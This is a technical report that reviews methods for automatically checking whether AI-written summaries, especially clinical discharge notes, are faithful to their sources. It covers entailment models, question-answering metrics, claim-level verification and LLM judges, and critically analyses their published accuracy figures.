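|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Genstrata | 79.5 | 76.5 | 87.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5 | 67.6 | 90.5 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0 | 67.3 | 87.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7 | 65.5 | 89.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7 | 67.2 | 87.0 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5 | 63.9 | 89.2 |
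| Qwen3-32B (2025) | Alibaba | 77.6 | 69.1 | 85.9 |

The order of the top systems means little, because the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore, 78.5 to 80.5, includes the scores of the next four. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, although they froze the system before running it on the test set and published its verdict on every claim. The test labels are public, so any of these models may have seen them in training. The average also hides large differences between datasets. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, all the leading systems score about 60%, not far above guessing.

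Sinha and GauntletScore were both tested on RAGTruth, which allows a rough comparison with embeddings. Sinha's detector, which relied partly on embedding distance, caught 94.5% of the errors but also flagged 87.7% of the faithful texts. GauntletScore caught 90.8% of the unsupported claims and flagged 15.1% of the supported ones. Sinha scored whole answers, while GauntletScore was tested on shorter claims, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap in false positives.

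### Two kinds of mistake behind one score

Balanced accuracy gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, so checkers with similar scores can differ a lot in how often they make each mistake. Hobbs and Hinson report both rates for the two decision models in their system, which they call Readers A and B without naming the products. Reader A passed 89.1% of supported claims and caught 66.6% of unsupported ones, and Reader B's rates were almost the same. The combined system caught 77.2% of unsupported claims but passed only 81.9% of supported ones. It rejected many fair paraphrases, particularly in a dataset of Wikipedia sentences.

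*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found the same trade-off when it tested Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Their balanced accuracies were 73.3% and 73.8%, too close to separate. But Jev passed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Astra passed only 28. The paper's other figures imply that Astra also rejected more of the 297 supported claims, about 79 compared with about 54 for Jev. Jev cost 5 cents per thousand claims and Astra cost $8.93.

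Jev's probabilities offer a partial solution. When Do Rosario and Atef accepted only its most confident verdicts, Jev passed just 2.1% of the unsupported claims, but it gave a verdict on only 35.2% of all claims, so the rest would need another check. Jev also got 10 of the 495 claims wrong while reporting complete certainty.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in their clinical notes. If Reader A's rates held there, a check of 1,000 sentences would catch about 10 of the 15 hallucinations and flag about 107 faithful sentences, so only one flag in 12 would be right. Clinicians would probably stop reading the warnings if so many were false. A larger share of flags is right when errors are more common. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of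 606 flags from an automatic verifier, in which 284 were confirmed as hallucinations and 235 were attributed to the verifier's mistakes. The rest came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. Wrong numeric thresholds were the most common type of confirmed hallucination.

### Long sources and scattered facts

Checkers are less accurate on longer sources. Reader A's balanced accuracy fell from 80.2% on sources under 200 words to 74.7% on sources of 800 words or more, and Reader B's fell from 80.5% to 74.3%. The datasets differ in how long their sources are, so length may not explain the whole drop.

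The AggreFact-CNN scores are the most worrying for anyone who summarises long documents. This dataset pairs full news articles with multi-sentence summaries. Of its 558 summaries, 57 are unsupported, and these tend to be right apart from one detail. Reader A caught only 21 of them, while GauntletScore caught 33, largely because it checks a summary one sentence at a time. Most of the errors that only GauntletScore caught were two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, or a writer whom the article never names. These resemble the errors in the corrupted discharge notes, so reading both texts together doesn't guarantee that a model will notice a swap. However, AI agents rather than people sorted these errors into types, and 57 cases is a small sample.

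Cutting the source into short passages brings the input closer to the model's training data, but the check can then miss support that is spread across several passages. A doctor might say, "Let's stop the warfarin. I'd like you on apixaban instead. Five milligrams, twice a day." No single sentence there supports "Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily", so a sentence-by-sentence check would rate each one neutral and flag a faithful summary. Longer passages would solve this but bring back the problem with length. *NLI4CT* (2023), which introduced a set of statements about clinical trial reports, notes that a model often has to work out which drug a dose or frequency belongs to.

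Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, planted errors of this sort in summaries of news and encyclopedia articles and asked language models to name the type of error. GPT-5 named the right type for 57% of wrong entities, 42% of errors that confused who a pronoun referred to or merged two people's actions, and 17% of reversed causes or time sequences. Models that Bai and colleagues trained on similar planted errors scored above 85% on the last two types. GPT-5 would flag more errors than its figures suggest, because a model scores nothing if it detects an error but names the wrong type. Some error types also had very few examples. On FRANK, an older collection of errors that summarisation models really made, one of the trained models scored 77.2% balanced accuracy at the simpler task of detecting whether there was an error, barely more than GPT-5's 76.5%.

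### Numbers, units and negation

Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested checkers on 1,500 pairs, each made up of a scientific sentence and a restatement of it. Each pair has one of five labels: correct, wrong kind of unit, wrong scale, wrong relation or unsupported. Wrong scale means the value is off by a factor of ten or more, so 50 mg in place of 5 mg would count. A smaller change, such as 2.5 mg in place of 5 mg, would fall under wrong relation.

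Six ready-made checkers, including MiniCheck, had an F1 score of exactly 0 on wrong-scale errors. F1 combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its detections that are right, and its maximum is 1. Zhang concludes that none of the six can detect a wrong magnitude. But most of these checkers normally report only whether a claim is supported, and a score of exactly 0 from all six suggests that part of the failure comes from fitting their answers to five labels. They might have flagged many of these errors in a yes-or-no test.

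An entailment model that Zhang trained on the five labels did much better, with an F1 of 0.896 for wrong scale and 0.892 for wrong relation. But when Zhang converted the quantities in correct restatements to equivalent units, such as 95 °C to 368.15 K, the model accepted only 36.5% of them and misclassified most of the others as scale errors. A model like this might well wrongly flag "apixaban 5000 mcg" as an error.

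Training on converted examples raised the model's acceptance rate to 98.2% without lowering its overall score. The retrained embeddings, by contrast, lost sensitivity to names. The same program converted the training and test examples, though, so the 98.2% probably overstates the model's ability. Language models also supplied the benchmark's labels, which matched a person's judgment on 47 of 50 items.

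A rule that compares numbers can't replace such training. Hobbs and Hinson included one in GauntletScore, and on the test set it caught 29 unsupported claims while wrongly rejecting 107 supported ones. Summaries often round a figure or calculate a new one, so a number that doesn't appear in the source isn't necessarily wrong.

Calculation is hard even for general language models. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested 17 of them on 1,624 questions about patient measurements in clinical notes. Most found a stated value more than 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% on comparing or combining values. Checking "potassium fell during the stay" requires comparing values, while checking "potassium was 3.1 on Friday" only requires finding the right one.

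There is less evidence on negation, partly because the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard doesn't separate errors by type. In the MedFabric benchmark, the detector that read each answer along with the evidence missed a larger share of reversed negations than of changed numbers. Negation may therefore remain a weak point even for methods that can compare an answer directly with the evidence.

### Tests on clinical trial text

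*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) tested inference on medical text more directly. The competition's organisers took statements about breast cancer trial reports from *NLI4CT* and altered them in ways that either kept or changed the meaning. For example, if a treatment lasts 14 days, "2 weeks" keeps the meaning, while "3 hours" and "an entire year" change it.

They measured how often a system that had judged the original statement correctly changed its verdict when the meaning changed. They call this faithfulness, a term this report uses in a different sense. They also measured how often the verdict stayed the same when only the wording changed.

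| Model family | F1 on original statements | Verdict changed when the meaning did | Verdict kept when only the wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2 systems) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| DeBERTa (5 systems) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B (4 systems) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| BART (1 system) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Most classic entailment checks use a model like DeBERTa. DeBERTa matched GPT-4 on the original statements but missed about a quarter of the changes in meaning, while GPT-4 missed about a tenth. The BART system almost never reacted to a change in meaning, which was hard to tell from its ordinary score of 0.66. All of the systems date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

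Jullien and colleagues don't report separate results for altered numbers, which accounted for only 276 of the 1,776 alterations that changed the meaning. *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes one of the two systems that tied for the highest F1. That system was less consistent on reworded numbers than on most other rewordings. Numerical reasoning was also its main source of error in three of the four sections of the trial reports. The exception was the section on who could join a trial, which was much longer than the others.

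A later experiment found much lower accuracy on a different task, judging whether a treatment suits a patient. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien and colleagues gave six language models a patient's diagnosis, drug, dose and schedule, followed by a statement that the patient should benefit. The correct answer was always contradiction, because the treatment was unsafe or unsuitable, and the models' average accuracy was 0.04. An example of the design is a patient with severe kidney disease who takes metformin, a diabetes drug that is dangerous in that condition. The source doesn't mention the danger, and a faithfulness check isn't meant to detect it. The test had only ten such items, but it illustrates that a summary can pass a perfect entailment check and still repeat a dangerous prescription from the source.

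### Entailment scores and human ratings of trial summaries

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) compared entailment scores with a person's ratings of medical summaries. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 completed trials for doctors, patients and insurers, which made 1,800 summaries. An entailment model, DeBERTa-v3-small, compared each summary sentence with the whole trial record. Williams calculated the average support and contradiction probabilities and the share of sentences with a support probability above 0.5.

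One annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The average support probability agreed best with the overall ratings, but its rank correlation was only 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). For unsupported claims, the correlation was −0.058, effectively zero. Unsupported claims were also the worst problem in the summaries, with an average rating of 1.55.

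Williams explains this by arguing that an invented but plausible claim gets a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the source. But by the definition of entailment, such a claim is neutral and should get a low support probability. The result is therefore better evidence about this model and set-up than about entailment checks in general. DeBERTa models of this type usually accept about 512 tokens, so long trial records may not have fitted. The average support probability was also between 0.16 and 0.25 for all three summarisers, yet the annotator gave them fairly good marks for factual accuracy (2.29) and statistics (2.73). A model that gives nearly every claim a low score can't single out the unsupported ones. Averaging over sentences would also have hidden some errors.

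Another result supports the same conclusion. The contradiction score correlated most strongly with the rating for balanced reporting, and the correlation was positive. Higher ratings mean better summaries, so, as reported, summaries with more apparent contradictions tended to be rated as more balanced. Williams treats this as a sign that the score detects one-sided reporting, but a working score should correlate negatively with the rating.

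Williams also found that giving the summarisers related research abstracts raised the average support probability by 0.0125. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even that tiny change is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence of better summaries because the score tracks human judgment poorly. Entailment scores tracked human judgment much better on trivago's hotel highlights, where the sources were short descriptions instead of trial records full of results.

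### Letting embeddings find the passage

Running an entailment model on every pair of summary sentence and source passage is slow, so many developers combine the two methods. The embedding model finds the few passages closest to each summary sentence, often five, and the entailment model checks the sentence against only those. Guardrails AI's entailment validator works this way. With ten summary sentences and forty passages, the number of entailment checks falls from 400 to 50. At the speeds Faujdar and Kadvani measured on a laptop, the checks would take about 13 seconds instead of 103, plus one second for the embeddings. Compact entailment models also let a developer trace an error back to a specific passage, according to *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues, 2024).

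Embeddings are well suited to finding the source line for each summary sentence, because their insensitivity to "no" and to doses does no harm in a search. A search with a summary sentence containing "apixaban 2.5 mg" should find the source line with 5 mg, and the entailment model can then spot the difference.

The search can still return the wrong passages. If they are unrelated to the sentence, the verdict is neutral. A check that flags neutral verdicts will then catch an unfaithful sentence but also raise a false alarm on a faithful one. Flagging only contradictions avoids that false alarm but misses the unfaithful sentence. Abbreviations such as "RCC" are a likely cause of these search failures, since general embedding models often fail to match them with the full term. If the search finds the right passage for 90% of faithful sentences and the entailment model accepts 89% of those, only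 80% pass, and the false-alarm rate rises from 11% to 20%. The LLM-AggreFact scores don't include this loss, because the benchmark supplies the source text with each claim.

The most dangerous failure occurs when the search returns a passage that supports a wrong statement. Suppose the patient's record also contains a note from an earlier admission that reads "Stop apixaban and start warfarin 5 mg twice daily". The summary with the drugs swapped matches that old line word for word, so the search will return it and the entailment model will correctly label the summary fully supported. A better model can't fix this, so the developer has to restrict the search to the current note, or attach dates to the passages and check the dates too.

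## Do question-answering checks catch what similarity misses?

Question-answering checks can catch a wrong dose or two swapped drugs because they compare the dose or drug name on its own rather than as one word in a long sentence. They are weaker on negation, and they only catch errors that one of their questions covers. In the most detailed medical test, a single prompt to GPT-4o separated correct from incorrect summaries better than a purpose-built question-answering check on all three datasets, and was about 15 times faster.

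### How the method works

The method assumes that a faithful summary and its source will give the same answers to the same questions. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, describe five steps that most versions share:

1. Pick phrases in the summary to check, usually names and noun phrases.
2. For each phrase, have a model write a question that the phrase answers.
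3. Have a second model answer each question from the summary, and drop the question if the answer doesn't match the phrase.
4. Have the second model answer the remaining questions from the source.
5. Compare each answer with the original phrase and average the scores.

The table applies this to the corrupted discharge notes, with invented questions.

| Error in the summary | Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source |
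|---|---|---|---|
| Dose changed | What dose of apixaban should the patient take? | 2.5 mg | 5 mg |
| Drugs exchanged | Which drug should the patient stop? | apixaban | warfarin |
| Negation dropped | What does the patient have? | chest pain | chest pain, or no answer |
| Negation dropped | Does the patient have chest pain? | yes | no |

The second row exposes the drug swap, which scored a perfect 1 with the word-count embedding. The dropped "no" is harder to catch because most of these systems answer by copying a phrase from the text, and a model could easily copy "chest pain" out of "no chest pain". The check catches the error only if the model marks the question as unanswerable from the source, or if the question is yes-or-no. The standard methods don't include yes-or-no questions, because they build each question around a phrase from the summary.

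Step 3 can also let an error through. If the model fails to recover "2.5 mg" from the summary, the check drops the only question about the dose.

### From QAGS to QAFactEval

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) called their version of the method QAGS in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. It takes ten names and noun phrases from a summary and keeps the 20 most probable questions about them. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) developed a very similar system in *FEQA*. Both teams compared their scores with people's judgments of news summaries from two datasets, one of CNN and Daily Mail article highlights, which mostly copy the source, and XSum, which has one-sentence summaries of BBC articles that rephrase it heavily.

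In *QuestEval*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) added questions written from the source and checked whether the summary answered them. These questions can reveal omissions, the most common error in most studies of AI scribes. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested different models for each step and kept the best combination.

| Method | Main result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
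| QAGS | correlation with people of 0.55 (CNN/Daily Mail) and 0.17 (XSum) | BERTScore: 0.28 and 0.03 |
| FEQA | correlation of 0.32 and 0.26 | BERTScore: 0.11 and 0.10 |
| QuestEval | correlation of 0.42 and 0.29 | QAGS: 0.20 and 0.17 |
| QAFactEval | 77.8% balanced accuracy on six datasets | QuestEval: 68.2%; best entailment check: 75.7% |

Each method beat its predecessors in its own test, but the scores can't be compared across rows. QAGS scored 0.55 on the 235 CNN/Daily Mail summaries that Wang and colleagues collected, but 0.20 when Scialom and colleagues ran their own copy of it on a different set.

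QuestEval's extra questions, which are written from the source, don't help with faithfulness. When it used only the questions written from the summary, its correlations with people's judgments of consistency rose from 0.42 to 0.47 and from 0.29 to 0.33. The source questions check only whether the summary seems to contain an answer, and a wrong dose counts as an answer.

Wang and colleagues also tested QAGS on 373 source sentences, each paired with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence. QAGS identified the correct one 72.1% of the time, while three entailment models scored between 64.1% and 70.0%. Those entailment models are far weaker than the checkers of 2026.

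Wang and colleagues motivated QAGS partly with an example in which counting shared words doesn't distinguish a sentence about writing a paper in Vancouver from its negation. But QAGS might miss the difference too, because the obvious question is where the author is writing the paper, and a model could copy "Vancouver" from either sentence.

### Comparing the answers brings the problem back

QAGS and FEQA compare answers by word overlap, using an F1 score that is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with no word in common. The table shows this score for answers about the discharge note.

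| Answer from the summary | Answer from the source | Same meaning? | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 5 mg | no | 0.5 |
| apixaban | warfarin | no | 0 |
| Eliquis | apixaban | yes | 0 |
| 5000 mcg | 5 mg | yes | 0 |
| two times a day | twice daily | yes | 0 |

The wrong dose scores 0.5 because of the shared "mg", while all three correct answers score 0. Averaging hides the error further. If the check asks five questions about the summary with the wrong dose and the other four answers match, the summary scores 0.9.

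This happens with real summaries too. Wang and colleagues examined 400 questions about XSum summaries, and in 8% of cases both answers were right but shared too few words to count as a match. For example, one summary placed some mummified birds in "ancient Egypt" and the article in "six separate catacombs". A bigger problem was that the model answered 32.5% of the questions wrongly from the article, compared with 1.75% from the summary. In a similar check of 100 questions, Durmus and colleagues found that FEQA's answering model behaved correctly on 78%, and that word overlap penalised correct answers in 16%. For example, "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" score 0.5 at most, no better than the wrong dose.

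Embeddings are an obvious fix, since they can match synonyms. Comparing two short answers also avoids the dilution that affects whole sentences. With the word-count embedding, "2.5 mg" and "5 mg" have a similarity of 0.5, compared with 0.89 for the full sentences about the drugs. But Opitz and Michail found that trained embeddings are unreliable even on bare measurements. A check that compares answers by embedding can therefore pass the wrong dose even when it generates the right question and extracts both answers correctly.

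Fabbri and colleagues changed one part of QAFactEval at a time to measure how much the answer comparison matters. The best comparison method they tested was LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human judgments of whether an answer is right.

| How the check compares answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identical wording only | 68.4% |
| Word overlap | 71.7% |
| No comparison, only whether the source answers the question | 73.3% |
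| LERC | 77.5% |

Checking only whether the source answered each question worked slightly better than counting the words the answers shared, presumably because many of the errors were inventions that the source never mentions. This check wouldn't catch the wrong dose or the swapped drugs, since the discharge note answers both questions.

The ability to reply "no answer" is still valuable. When Fabbri and colleagues forced the model to give its best guess every time, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 72.1%. They explain that the model may guess the phrase being checked because it appears in the source in a different context. In their survey of faithfulness, Li and colleagues call mistakes that recombine the source's own content intrinsic errors, and copying "chest pain" without its "no" is an example.

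A better method of comparing answers doesn't always help, however. Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found that in some settings a worse method, or none at all, did about as well as the best one. They attribute this to properties of the datasets.

### Can the questions show where the error is?

In principle, a question-answering check can show a doctor which phrase is wrong and what the source has instead. Kamoi and colleagues tested this with QuestEval and QAFactEval on 346 news summaries in which people had marked the incorrect words. Both methods were worse at finding the errors than a trivial rule that flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun missing from the source.

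Question-answering checks can flag correct phrases because their questions copy errors from the summary. For example, a summary might name the right drug, apixaban, but give the wrong dose. To test the word "apixaban", the check might ask "What should the patient take at 2.5 mg twice daily?" The source has no drug at that dose, so a good model replies that there is no answer, and the check flags the correct drug. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval passed 92.8% of the correct phrases when the question contained no error, but only 65.4% when it contained an invented detail. These false flags do little harm if the check only has to pass or fail the whole summary, since the summary does contain an error, but they matter if a doctor has to use them to correct the note.

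Shorter questions copy fewer errors but can be too vague. For example, "What dose should the patient take?" has several correct answers if the source lists several drugs. To test whether better questions would solve this, Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions for 150 summaries, in short, medium and long versions. No length located errors better than QAFactEval's automatic questions. Choosing the best question for each phrase did help, but that choice required already knowing where the errors were.

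Question-answering checks also don't test every word directly. About 26% of the incorrect words in these summaries were outside the names and noun phrases that the methods select. A question about something else can still include a wrong verb. For example, a question that contains "stop" tests the verb as well as the drug.

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer entailment checks, because a question long enough to be unambiguous contains nearly the whole sentence, and answering it is close to judging entailment. That argument is convincing, but the trivial rule's better performance is less relevant to clinical notes. The rule would flag "2.5" but pass the swapped drugs and the false chest pain, because those words are all in the source.

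### A version for medical summaries

*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) adapts the method to summaries that explain medical research to the public. These summaries often add definitions and background that the scientific abstract lacks. In the paper's sample of 200 human-written summaries, 44% of the sentences were explanations of this kind, and annotators couldn't trace about two-thirds of those to the abstract.

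PlainQAFact first uses a small classifier to label each sentence as a simplification or an explanation. Llama 3.1 8B then picks out key phrases. Other models write the questions, discard unanswerable ones and look for the answers. They search only the abstract for a simplification, but for an explanation they also search passages retrieved from medical textbooks and a clinical reference library. BERTScore compares the answers. Because it accepts outside evidence, PlainQAFact partly tests factuality. That suits patient leaflets, but in a clinical note the outside evidence could support a usual dose that no doctor ordered.

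You and Guo tested it on two sets of 200 correct and 200 altered summaries, and on a third set, FareBio, which contains summaries written by seven language models. The table gives each method's AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | PlainFact | CELLS | FareBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked for a score | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.757 |
| PlainQAFact | 0.964 | 0.938 | 0.661 |
| QAFactEval | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.816 |
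| QuestEval | 0.701 | 0.664 | 0.864 |

The high scores in the first two columns are weak evidence that a method would catch a single wrong dose, because GPT-4o had altered every sentence in the incorrect summaries. A method that averages over sentences can easily separate a summary that is wrong throughout from one that is right throughout. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in recognising its own alterations. FareBio contains errors that models made unprompted, but only 33 of its summaries count as incorrect, and You and Guo consider its labels unreliable. PlainQAFact's result on FareBio is consistent with guessing.

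PlainQAFact's most serious weakness is with numbers. In one FareBio summary, a range of values had been cut off so that it ended in 0, a number that isn't in the source. PlainQAFact generated a question about which group of people the range applied to, got "physicians" from both texts and detected no error. You and Guo acknowledge that it often fails to pick out numbers, which then go unchecked. Its instructions probably contribute, since they tell Llama to extract "the most important keywords", and a dose isn't an obvious keyword. A developer could change them to request every number and unit, but PlainQAFact would still compare the answers using BERTScore. You and Guo suggest replacing that step with an entailment model.

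PlainQAFact takes about 30 seconds per summary on a data-centre graphics processor, while GPT-4o takes about two seconds and costs about one cent. Checking 1,000 summaries would take more than eight hours with PlainQAFact, compared with about 33 minutes and $10 with GPT-4o. The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) already noted that question-answering checks require a lot of computation.

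A doctor can inspect PlainQAFact's work, which is a better argument for the method than its stability. "Dose of apixaban: 2.5 mg in the summary, 5 mg in the source" is more useful than a score of 62 out of 100. You and Guo argue that PlainQAFact is more stable because its results barely changed over five runs while GPT-4o's varied widely, but they ran GPT-4o as a judge at a temperature of 1, which makes its output more random.

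### Choosing the questions in advance

Several recent systems still ask questions but no longer write them from the summary, so the questions can't copy its errors. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives a language model the source, the summary and a fixed list of questions about faithfulness. The model answers each question with a score from 0 to 10 and a justification, and its instructions include looking for misrepresented entities, quantities and relationships. This removes most of the pipeline, including the step that puts the two doses side by side, so the model has to spot the difference itself.

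*AgentsEval* (2026) keeps that step. It evaluates medical imaging reports by choosing the clinical indicators that matter, extracting each one's value from a reference report and the generated report, and scoring how well the values agree. It needs a correct report to compare with, which a hospital won't have for a new scan. For a discharge summary, though, the source note could serve as the reference. The questions would cover the dose, frequency and action (start, stop or continue) for every drug. They would also cover whether each symptom is present or absent, which would catch the dropped "no".

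Haredasht, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, had clinicians define the key facts of a hospital stay and a panel of language models vote on whether the summary included each one. They compared the panel with a majority vote of seven physicians. This method is practical for testing a summariser on a fixed set of cases, but not for every new patient, because a clinician has to read the record first.

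A list of questions drawn up in advance can't catch an invented fact that nobody thought to ask about. If a summary wrongly adds that the patient has diabetes, questions about the drugs and the chest pain will still get the right answers. *DischargeSim* (2025) has the same limitation. It tests discharge summaries by having a simulated patient answer comprehension questions using only the summary. The patient got 83.4% right with summaries by GPT-5-mini and 63% to 64% with those by two small models. These scores measure how much of the important information a summary conveys, so a summary could score well and still contain a false statement. Catching additions requires checking every statement in the summary.

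## Does checking one claim at a time work better?

Judging a summary in parts can catch a single error that judging the whole summary at once misses. Splitting sentences into still smaller claims tends to help with weak checkers and long texts, but it often makes strong checkers worse and can lose the detail that needed checking. LLM judges, which now do most of this checking, can agree with clinicians about as often as clinicians agree with one another, but clinicians rarely agree on which statements are unsupported.

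### The pipeline and how a bad split breaks it

Claim-level verification has five steps:

1. Split the summary into claims that each state one fact.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Find the passages in the source that bear on the claim.
4. Decide whether those passages support it.
5. Combine the verdicts.

A good split of the discharge summary with the wrong dose gives five claims.

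| Claim from the summary | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has no chest pain. | Patient has no chest pain. | supported |
| The doctor told the patient to stop warfarin. | Stop warfarin | supported |
| The doctor told the patient to start apixaban. | start apixaban | supported |
| Each dose of apixaban is 2.5 mg. | apixaban 5 mg | contradicted |
| The patient should take apixaban twice daily. | twice daily | supported |

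The wrong dose is now the whole content of one claim, so correct details can't mask it. But if the splitter writes "Apixaban was started" and leaves out the dose, the source supports every remaining claim and the summary passes. A claim that reads "The dose is 2.5 mg" is almost as bad, because it doesn't name the drug. If the patient also takes 2.5 mg of a blood-pressure medicine, the search may find that line and the checker will accept the claim.

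The rewriting step is meant to prevent such vagueness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a language model to replace pronouns and incomplete names, restore missing relations of time, cause and comparison, and add background that the claim depends on. But the model might also "correct" 2.5 mg of apixaban to the usual 5 mg. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore tells its splitter to copy claims word for word, so that it doesn't correct errors in the summary. A claim copied this way may not make sense alone, so a developer has to weigh one risk against the other.

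Combining the verdicts can also hide the error. Four of the five claims are supported, so the summary gets an average score of 0.8 and passes a majority vote. *CREDENCE* (2026) argues for splitting a claim because two supported parts can outweigh a contradicted third. But it describes its own method of combining verdicts both as a majority vote, which would bring the problem back, and as a rule that one refuted part refutes the whole claim. A faithfulness check needs the second rule.

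### From biographies to hospital records

In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits LLM-written biographies into "atomic facts", checks each against Wikipedia and reports the share that is supported. This measures factuality, not faithfulness, but the same steps work with a patient's record in place of Wikipedia. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a successor called SAFE covered more subjects and added steps that clarify vague references and drop irrelevant claims. VeriScore then extracted only claims that a checker could verify, using the surrounding sentences for context. That filter could be dangerous in a discharge note because it might discard "Stop warfarin", which is an instruction and therefore neither true nor false.

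Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, tested the method on the records of 100 intensive-care patients. An LLM, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a summary of each hospital stay from the patient's notes, then split both the summary and the notes into claims. For each summary claim, embeddings and a reranking model found up to 50 related facts in the record, and Llama classified the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed. One summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, and VeriFact flagged this because the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason. A similarity check would probably have passed the sentence because it has the right patient, the right treatment and a condition the patient had.

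Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements from the LLM's summaries and the doctors' original ones, and their majority verdict became the standard. On the LLM's summaries, the best version of VeriFact matched that standard for 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks text against a record better than the average clinician.

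The comparison favors VeriFact, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one clinician's opinion. If two clinicians make independent mistakes and agree 88.5% of the time, each must be right about 94% of the time. By that rough calculation, VeriFact does worse than a typical clinician on claims and about as well on sentences. The researchers also picked the best of many configurations using the same labels they report results on. Since most statements in an LLM's summary are supported (27 of 30 in their published example), a check that passed everything would also score close to 90%.

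Agreement was much lower on possible errors. Among claims from the LLM's summaries that at least one clinician marked as not supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time. That is about the rate we would see if one of the three clinicians disagreed with the other two on every claim, since only one of the three pairs would then agree. Across the whole dataset, the published counts imply that all three clinicians chose "not supported" for only about 4% to 8% of the statements that any of them marked that way. The label also covers partly supported statements, which leaves room for judgement. Clinicians should find it easier to agree on a changed dose.

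VeriFact did better when it retrieved more facts and when it searched the whole record instead of only the current admission. That complicates the advice to restrict the search so that an old note can't support a false statement. Adding dates to the retrieved facts made little difference, which suggests the judge made little use of them. On summaries by the original doctors, who knew things the available notes didn't contain, agreement was about 79% even with the two negative verdicts merged.

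### How reliable is the splitting?

Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FactEHR*, tested how well language models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into separate facts. From the same discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B produced only 0.60. Clinicians who reviewed 20 notes found that every GPT-4o fact they checked was correct, but only 45% of Llama's were. Only one of the 20 splits they reviewed for completeness captured everything in the note.

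If the splitter drops a claim from the summary, any error in that claim goes unchecked. If it drops a fact from the patient's record, a correct claim may lose its support and trigger a false alarm. Munnangi and colleagues tested splitting on notes, which is harder because notes are longer and messier than LLM-written summaries. VeriFact's designers found that 19.8% of the sentences an ordinary sentence splitter produced from doctors' own summaries were fragments, questions or instructions, compared with 0.4% of the LLM splitter's claims. The LLM made other mistakes. For example, it took a list of tests that showed no sign of several conditions and extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had found no infection around the eye.

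Splitting ordinary prose is easier. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims from 15 answers on general subjects. Only one claim misstated the original, and 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends a simple safeguard, which is to discard any claim that the sentence it came from doesn't support. With the paper's own splitter, this removed 1.2 of 43.5 claims on average. The check catches inventions but not omissions, so it wouldn't recover the lost dose.

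### A panel of models on cancer research

In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), five language models extracted 19,646 facts from summaries and voted on whether the source abstract supported each one. The summaries were of published cancer abstracts, not patients' records. Agreement with the human experts was highest when the researchers accepted a fact only if at least four of the five models did. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would give, was then 0.67, compared with 0.43 among the experts and 0.40 among the individual models.

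The four-vote rule was the best of several the researchers compared, so 0.67 is probably somewhat optimistic. They also counted facts the experts labelled "partly ok" as faithful, and that group could include a correct drug with a wrong dose. In a separate test, GPT-4o altered facts subtly, moderately or enough to contradict the text. The models gave lower support scores to more severe changes and labelled most contradictions as hallucinations. The subtle changes, which are the most like a wrong dose, were the hardest to catch.

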